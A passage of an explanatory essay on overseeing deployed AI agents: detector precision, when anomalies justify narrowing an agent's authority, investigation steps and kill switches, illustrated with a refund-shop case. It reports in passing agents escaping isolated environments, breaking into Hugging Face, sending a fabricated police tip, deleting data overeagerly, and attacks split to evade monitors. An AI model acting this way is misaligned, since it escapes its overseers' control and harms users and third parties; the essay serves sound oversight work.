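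In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a lightweight filter selects which actions a language model examines. The filter reduced the false-positive rate from 11.8% to 5.9% and recall from 81.5% to 72.8%. At a 2% base rate, precision would rise from 12% to 20%. But the test had only 68 safe runs, so the lower false-positive rate amounts to four fewer false alarms. The filter also reduced the text processed by the language model by 69%, a result that is better established.

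### Whether low precision makes detection useless

One could object that a detector whose alerts are 92% false is not worth running. Whether that is right depends on what a review costs and what a miss costs. A review pays for itself if

precision × loss prevented > cost of one review

Suppose a review costs $5. At a precision of 7.6%, staff open about 13 alerts for each hijacked session they find, which costs $66. At a 2% attack rate, they would open 50 random sessions to find one without the detector, which costs $250. The detector is useful if a hijack costs more than $66, which it easily could if an agent can reach customer data. If a hijack would cost $50,000, a $5 review would be worth it even if only one alert in 10,000 were real.

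If a bad refund costs the shop only $45 on average, precision has to exceed 11% for reviews to recover more than they cost. The medium setting passes, recovering $720 for $575 of reviews, a net gain of $145. The strict setting has a larger net gain of $301, because it recovers $450 for $149. Moving from strict to medium adds 85 alerts but finds only six more bad refunds, so the additional alerts have a precision of 7%, below the required 11%. An owner should check the precision of the additional alerts as well as the overall precision.

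The consequences also vary by action. Anthropic's internal log of its models' overeager actions includes deleting remote branches of code after misreading an instruction and attempting to change the structure of a live database. Using a single alert threshold for both would make little sense if one is easy to undo and the other is not.

These sums hold only if an alert arrives in time to prevent the loss. Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first flag comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. By that standard, all the monitors they tested did poorly on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, even though some had an AUROC of 0.95. A flag raised after the refund has left the account may still help the shop recover some of the money, but less than an earlier flag would have saved.

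The objection is strongest when people stop reading the alerts. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version of Axelsson's paper, cites research suggesting that most operators in places such as power stations and paper mills would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its alerts were false. Axelsson found no such experiments with security staff. If the same holds for the refund shop, a precision of 14% is too low for alerts that interrupt people, even if each review would pay for itself. The shop could put the flagged sessions in a daily review queue and send urgent messages only when both checks flag a session.

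*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma: acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It analyses policies that wait before responding. Waiting is reasonable for a $45 refund but not for an irreversible action. Restricting the agent automatically is also disruptive, because most of the interrupted sessions will be harmless.

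### Trends in the alert rate

Alerts that are individually weak can still reveal a change across many sessions. If recall and the false-positive rate are known, the shop can estimate the base rate from the share of sessions that the detector flags:

base rate ≈ (alert rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models that judge other models' work. At the medium setting, 115 alerts in 2,000 sessions is a rate of 5.75%, and the formula gives a base rate of 1%, or 20 bad sessions. If alerts rose to 145, or 7.25%, the estimate would triple to 3%, or 60 bad sessions, although two-thirds of the alerts would still be false. If the base rate had stayed at 1%, chance would produce that many alerts in fewer than 1% of weeks.

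The estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were actually 4% instead of 5%, the original 115 alerts would imply a base rate of 2.3%. To measure a 5% rate to within half a percentage point, the shop would have to check about 7,300 harmless sessions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that, for rare violations, most of the checking effort has to go to harmless cases. An increase in unusual but harmless sessions would also raise the alert rate, so staff should review a random sample before concluding that failures have become more common.

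A week without alerts is hard to interpret when the detector has low recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model judge that caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns in live transaction agents. The judge raised no alerts on one set of conversations that contained defects, and no correction can recover the true rate from zero alerts. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the paper estimates that the true share could be between 29% and 56%, but offers this range only as a rough illustration.

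## What an anomaly justifies: investigation and narrower authority

Even if most alerts are false, the way an agent got its authority gives its owner a reason to act on an alert before knowing whether anything is wrong.

### The argument from lost support

For week nine, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The shop lets the agent pay refunds without asking because a safety case showed that the risk was acceptable.
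2. The safety case relies on assumptions, including that the agent reads the refund policy before it pays.
3. The fall in the policy-read share from 95% to 65% is evidence that this assumption no longer holds.
4. Without the assumption, the safety case does not show that the risk is acceptable.
5. So the shop should investigate and, until it knows more, limit the agent to what the remaining evidence supports.

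None of these steps mentions a wrong refund. The conclusion would follow even if every payment in week nine had been correct.

Some companies make their approvals conditional from the start. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". If the shop had granted the authority without stating a reason, nobody could tell whether an anomaly undermined the basis for it.

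The third premise is the weakest because many anomalies don't affect any of the safety case's assumptions. For example, the safety case would still hold if the agent changed how often it looks up orders, so the shop would have no reason to restrict refunds.

The fourth premise holds only for claims that depend on the assumption. The payment tool rejects refunds above $500 whatever the agent has read, so the claim about oversized refunds still holds. But the claim about refunds the shop did not owe depends on the assumption and no longer holds, so the restriction should apply to those refunds, not to order lookups.

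### Evidence against a claim and loss of support for it

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a conclusion. Suppose a visitor concludes that a vase is red because it looks red. If its owner tells her that it is white, she has evidence against her conclusion, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If she learns instead that a red lamp lights the room, she has an undercutting defeater: the vase may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

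The fall in policy reads undercuts the claim that the agent pays refunds correctly, whereas an audit that found many wrong refunds would rebut it. The agent paid few wrong refunds in the trial, but it nearly always read the policy first. Now that it often doesn't, the trial is little evidence that its refunds are correct. The shop cannot conclude that the new refunds are wrong, but it is back where it would be without the trial, in which case it would have had staff approve refunds.

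The trial is still good evidence about refunds that come directly after a policy read, which made up 1,300 of the 2,000 in week nine. It no longer supports the other 700, so the shop has a reason to hold refunds like those, but not the rest.

New information can also discredit the anomaly itself. If a logging fault had deleted a third of the policy reads, the 65% figure would no longer be evidence about the agent, and the trial would again support the agent's authority.

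Losing its reason to trust the 700 refunds can justify the shop in restricting the agent, even if it has gained no reason to distrust them. This is partly because the shop granted the authority on a condition. The rest of the case depends on how much harm would come from restricting the agent needlessly, compared with leaving it alone when it should be restricted.

### When narrowing authority pays

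Suppose a harmful fault in the refund agent would cost the shop $40,000 over the coming week. Holding every refund that does not directly follow a policy read would avoid 90% of this, or $36,000. Staff would need about three minutes for each of the 700 held refunds, which would cost roughly $900. Narrowing the agent's authority pays if

probability of a harmful fault > cost of narrowing / (loss × share avoided)

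The right-hand side is 900/36,000, or 2.5%.

An anomaly can raise the probability above this threshold while leaving harm unlikely. Suppose the shop normally expects a harmful fault in one week in 200, and a fall like week nine's is ten times as likely in a week with a fault as in one without. The odds rise from 1:199 to 10:199, a probability of 4.8%. There is still a 95% chance that nothing is wrong, but holding the refunds is worthwhile.

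These inputs are guesses. If the fall were only five times as likely in a faulty week, the probability would be 2.45%, just under the 2.5% threshold. But the shop only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value.

The threshold depends heavily on whether the shop can undo the damage, and on whether it can undo the restriction.

| Restriction and circumstances | Loss from a fault | Cost of restriction | Worthwhile above |
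|---|---|---|---|
| Hold refunds for a week | $40,000 | $900 | 2.5% |
| Hold refunds, when the shop could recover 60% of the money | $16,000 | $900 | 6.3% |
| Hold refunds, when a fault would also leak customer data | $400,000 | $900 | 0.25% |
| Replace the agent permanently | $40,000 | $20,000 | 56% |

At 4.8%, the shop should hold the refunds unless it could easily recover the money. The same evidence is far too weak to justify replacing the agent.

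A quick inquiry lowers the threshold. Suppose a one-day inquiry costs $150 and always finds any harmful fault. The shop could hold refunds for that day, at a cost of about $130, and keep holding them only if the inquiry found a fault. A false alarm would then cost $280 instead of $900. If losses build up evenly over the week, this plan beats doing nothing whenever the probability of a fault is above about 0.8%. If the inquiry missed one fault in five, the threshold would rise only to about 1%.

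### How weak the evidence of harm can be

In chatbot conversations, a worsening of the user's mood is a weak signal that the assistant has misbehaved. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then judge whether the assistant had done anything to cause it. Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave.

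A conversation with worsening mood can be twice as likely to contain a violation and still probably contain none. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of those with worsening mood would. Sheahan does not give the underlying rate, and AI judges searched for the violations, so some verdicts may be wrong.

Worsening mood can still draw attention to mistakes that are otherwise hard to see. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows. The error became clear only when the user complained that all the data had gone. In another conversation, the judge flagged distress in messages asking someone for money, which the user wanted the assistant to rewrite. The flag was useful because the conversation looked like a possible scam, although the mood had little to do with the assistant's mistake.

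Coding agents show a similar pattern. Kahn (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* that the company's monitor had analysed roughly a million coding tasks, and that most flagged events came from misunderstanding or overeagerness rather than adversarial intent. However, an overeager agent can still delete data.

Drug regulators have acted on weak signals for decades. European rules define a safety signal as information suggesting a new link between a medicine and an event that is "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". A common statistic is the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the share of a drug's reports that mention an event by the same share for other drugs. In 2001, Evans, Waller and Davis described its use in Britain. They tested 15 new drugs, looking for a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases and a chi-squared value of at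 least 4. About 70% of the signals were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illnesses, and 17% needed further evaluation.

A regulator may also restrict a product while it investigates. In April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare clotting disorder among more than 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. The link turned out to be real, but the agencies did not have to prove it before recommending the pause.

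The comparison with agents fails in several ways. A report of a side effect starts with a patient who has become ill, and investigators have to work out whether the drug was responsible. In week nine, the shop knows that something has changed but not whether anyone has been harmed. Regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, whereas the shop has a log of every session. A drug's composition also stays the same, so years of reports can accumulate. An agent can change overnight, which makes old evidence less relevant and can expose every customer to the same fault at once. However, the shop can replay a session with one thing changed, which a doctor can't do with a patient.

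### Costs and risks of restricting an agent

False alarms take staff away from useful work. If each alarm has a 4.8% chance of being real, the shop would restrict its agent about 21 times for each real fault. Those restrictions would cost $18,900 and save $36,000, so the policy would save money on average even though most restrictions would be unnecessary. This calculation supports restricting only the affected action. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations may suspend an entire system unnecessarily if they cannot establish the scope of an incident.

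The calculation also depends on staff investigating the twenty-first anomaly as carefully as the first. After a long run of false alarms, they may stop looking properly. If they lifted the restriction too early in half of the real cases, the savings would fall to about $18,000, less than the cost. The shop can reduce this problem by letting only indicators tied to a safety-case assumption trigger restrictions, and by combining alerts with the same cause into one case. It can also occasionally plant a fault in a copy of its data to see whether staff find it.

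Restricting an agent can also cause harm. Customers may need the held refunds to pay their rent, and stopping a coding agent halfway through a database change may leave the database unusable. If delayed refunds cost the shop another $2,000 in complaints and compensation, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 8.1%, and the evidence from week nine no longer justifies holding them. These harms are easier to estimate before an emergency. Saul (2026), who manages incident response at Amazon's cloud business, recommends deciding in advance what the team can isolate without breaking production, and how much harm doing nothing would cause.

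Owners may also mistake a period without anomalies for proof of safety. If the shop's indicators would reveal a harmful fault half the time, a week without anomalies only lowers the probability of a fault from 0.5% to about 0.25%. Real problems have gone undetected for much longer than a week. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, cites a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police and that nobody noticed for 72 days.

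### Steps of an investigation

The shop should first preserve the evidence by copying the logs, including rejected calls, and recording the exact versions of the model, prompt and tools before anyone tries a fix. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a US government workshop found AI incidents hard to reproduce because a system may respond differently under similar conditions. If a fault occurs in 10% of runs, a single rerun has a 90% chance of missing it, and the shop would need 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

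The shop can then work through six possible causes, starting with the cheapest to check.

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| Logging fault | Whether the payment provider and order database recorded the same events as the log |
| Release | Which versions changed, and how the old and new versions handle the same stored requests |
| Task mix | What the trial's rates predict for this week's mix of requests |
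| Environment | Product recalls, courier problems, tool errors and other outside events |
| Attack | Repeated accounts, customers or phrases, and instructions hidden in text the agent read |
| Agent | Whether the behaviour still occurs with the same versions, tools and requests |

The order of checks should change if delay is dangerous. If money is flowing to a single account, the shop should check for an attack first. An innocent explanation also has to account for the whole change. A release might explain why the agent reads the policy less often but not why it pays more refunds.

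Once staff find the cause of an anomaly, they still need to check what else it affected. OpenAI's framework requires an investigation to determine an incident's root cause, scope and impact. If a faulty tool caused the anomaly, other agents that use the tool may have the same problem.

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend preserving rejected tool calls and examining similar agents. They also recommend that humans verify key facts and that models from outside the original model's family cross-check them.

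The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions, such as unauthorised financial transactions, that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions count as instructed, so whether a wrong refund meets the definition can depend on whether an attacker caused it. A shop needs one process for both cases because it often won't know the cause when the inquiry starts. The practices also cover near-misses, in which an incident was imminent or a reasonably foreseeable risk.

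### A ladder of restrictions

Restricting an agent before finding the cause is common advice in computer security. SC Media's *Effective incident response plans elusive for most cybersecurity teams* quotes Bradley Smith, an executive at BeyondTrust, which sells security software. He argues that teams must contain an attack before they investigate it, and recommends approving the possible restrictions in advance and measuring their effect on operations. He is concerned with AI-assisted attackers, who can complete an attack in less than a day. Most anomalies are less urgent, so the shop needs milder options too.

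| Restriction | When to use it | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff review more sessions afterwards | An unexplained anomaly that affects no assumption | Staff find the cause, or the larger sample shows no problem |
| Staff approve the affected action | A breached indicator tied to an assumption | The assumption holds again, or the owner approves a revised safety case |
| Lower limits on amounts and daily totals | Unexplained growth in effects | Payments match the orders and returned goods |
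| Read-only access | Signs of fraud, or a gate that no longer blocks forbidden actions | A replay shows that the repaired gate stops the same actions |
| Complete stop, with all access credentials revoked | Unauthorised access or interference with monitors | The team has rebuilt the system from a known version and tested its controls, and senior managers accept the risk |

An owner can start at any level. Claude Code has an automatic version of the staff-approval requirement, since it returns to manual approval after repeated denials. Revoking credentials matters in a complete stop because an agent can reach several connected services, and isolating one computer may leave other services exposed.

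The October practices include shutdowns that don't require evidence of harm. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want operators to have shutdown policies for monitor outages as well as for unintended activity. An agent may behave perfectly while its monitor is down, but an approval that relied on the monitor has lost part of its justification.

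Lifting a restriction takes more evidence than imposing one. A restriction is justified once the case for the agent's full authority loses support, and restoring that authority requires the case to be supported again. A clean record under the restriction may not provide that support. If the agent spent two weeks with read-only access, it could not have paid a wrong refund, so those weeks provide no evidence of how it would handle payments. The shop would learn more by letting the agent propose refunds and having staff judge each one.

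The agencies ask operators to check, before a restart, that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. National Law Review mentions replaying the incident as one way to do this. The operator should also write down the remaining risk and who accepted it.

### OpenAI's deadlines

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI put the burden of proof on people who want an activity to continue. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives responding teams 30 minutes to "conclusively determine" that a critical alert is false, so any remaining doubt is a reason to pause.

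The reviewers can examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research has shown a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe its motives. Innocent-looking reasoning therefore isn't enough to show that an alert is false.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Alert, once monitoring has surfaced a concern | Target of 30 minutes |
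| High-priority page, after the first alert | Typically 15 minutes |
| Teams show that the alert is false, or pause | 30 minutes |
| Model output ends, after an instruction to stop | At most 35 seconds |

During a training run on 20 September, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. NDTV Profit reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected and that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said there had been confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Reaching the internet this way looks like a breach of a critical boundary. If OpenAI classed it as one, the pause came about two hours after the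 deadline, even though detection had worked well.

OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a service that can cut off a research job's access to model output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Each time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job is still authorised, so the cutoff does not depend on the job's own code obeying a shutdown command. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses all requests.

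The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor gives the instruction, so a faster switch would not have settled the confusion in September about whether to use it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many interventions followed false alerts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the benefits outweigh the lost research.

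OpenAI also replayed the behaviour recorded in the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that this was the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation.

A business that uses OpenAI's models cannot assume that this process covers its own agents. According to NDTV Profit, the external version of the monitoring does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's staff, though business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The refund shop would need its own responder, who could act more slowly than OpenAI does. At 2,000 refunds a week, an hour's delay lets about 12 refunds through, worth $540. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*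 reports a workshop warning that agent failures may unfold faster than responders can react. Agents that act too fast for people to intervene need restrictions that apply automatically.

### What happened in week nine

The shop discovered the two breached thresholds on the Monday of week ten. The refunds manager could have taken a working day to explain the fall in policy reads before holding any refunds, but held them at once because a one-day hold would cost only about $130. The finance manager set a daily limit on total refunds.

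The log was accurate. The payment provider had also recorded 2,000 refunds.

The version field showed that a release at the start of week nine had changed the order lookup tool to return the refund policy along with the order's details. Of the 700 refunds that did not directly follow a policy read, 640 came directly after an order lookup, and the other 60 came later in sessions that had already included a lookup. The agent had therefore received the policy text before all 700 refunds.

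This explained the missing policy reads but not the extra $31,500. Staff found that 500 sessions concerned a kettle that its maker had recalled. Many customers had bought more than one, and these sessions produced 1,025 refunds. The other 1,500 sessions produced 975 refunds, or 0.65 per session, the same rate as in the trial. The kettle cost about $45, so the mean refund had not changed.

Staff found no sign of fraud. The kettles had arrived at the warehouse, no order had refunds above its price, and no account had received an unusual total in refunds. Staff then reviewed all 700 refunds and found that seven, or 1%, were wrong. In the trial, the error rate was also 1% for refunds made directly after the agent read the policy. It was 4% for the other refunds, which would have meant 28 wrong refunds out of 700.

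The low share of escalations also had an innocent explanation. The agent had not escalated seven of the 16 doubtful cases in the sample. In all seven, the customer was returning a kettle without a receipt, which staff had judged doubtful under the ordinary policy. The recall terms waived the receipt requirement, so the agent had no reason to escalate these cases.

The anomaly had done no harm, and the shop had spent about $900 reviewing correct behaviour. Holding the refunds was still the right decision given what the shop knew on Monday. The inquiry also found that the safety case no longer described the system.

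The shop replaced the policy-read indicator with the share of refunds for which the agent had received the current policy text earlier in the session, through either tool. It could not reuse the 90% threshold, because that was calculated from error rates under the old arrangement. Until the shop had new data, the payment tool would hold every refund for which the policy text was missing.

The release had also made the agent dependent on the order lookup for policy text. If the lookup returned an outdated policy, the agent could make the same mistake in every session. The safety case now assumes that this text is current, and the shop checks it daily against the master copy.

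The recall should have triggered an alert about the task mix, because a quarter of sessions involved a type of request that never occurred in the trial. No alert fired because the classifier had no label for recalls and had filed them under damaged items. The shop added a label, and staff handled recall requests until the shop had tested the agent on them. The risk owner then approved the revised safety case, froze new reference figures and lifted the hold on refunds.
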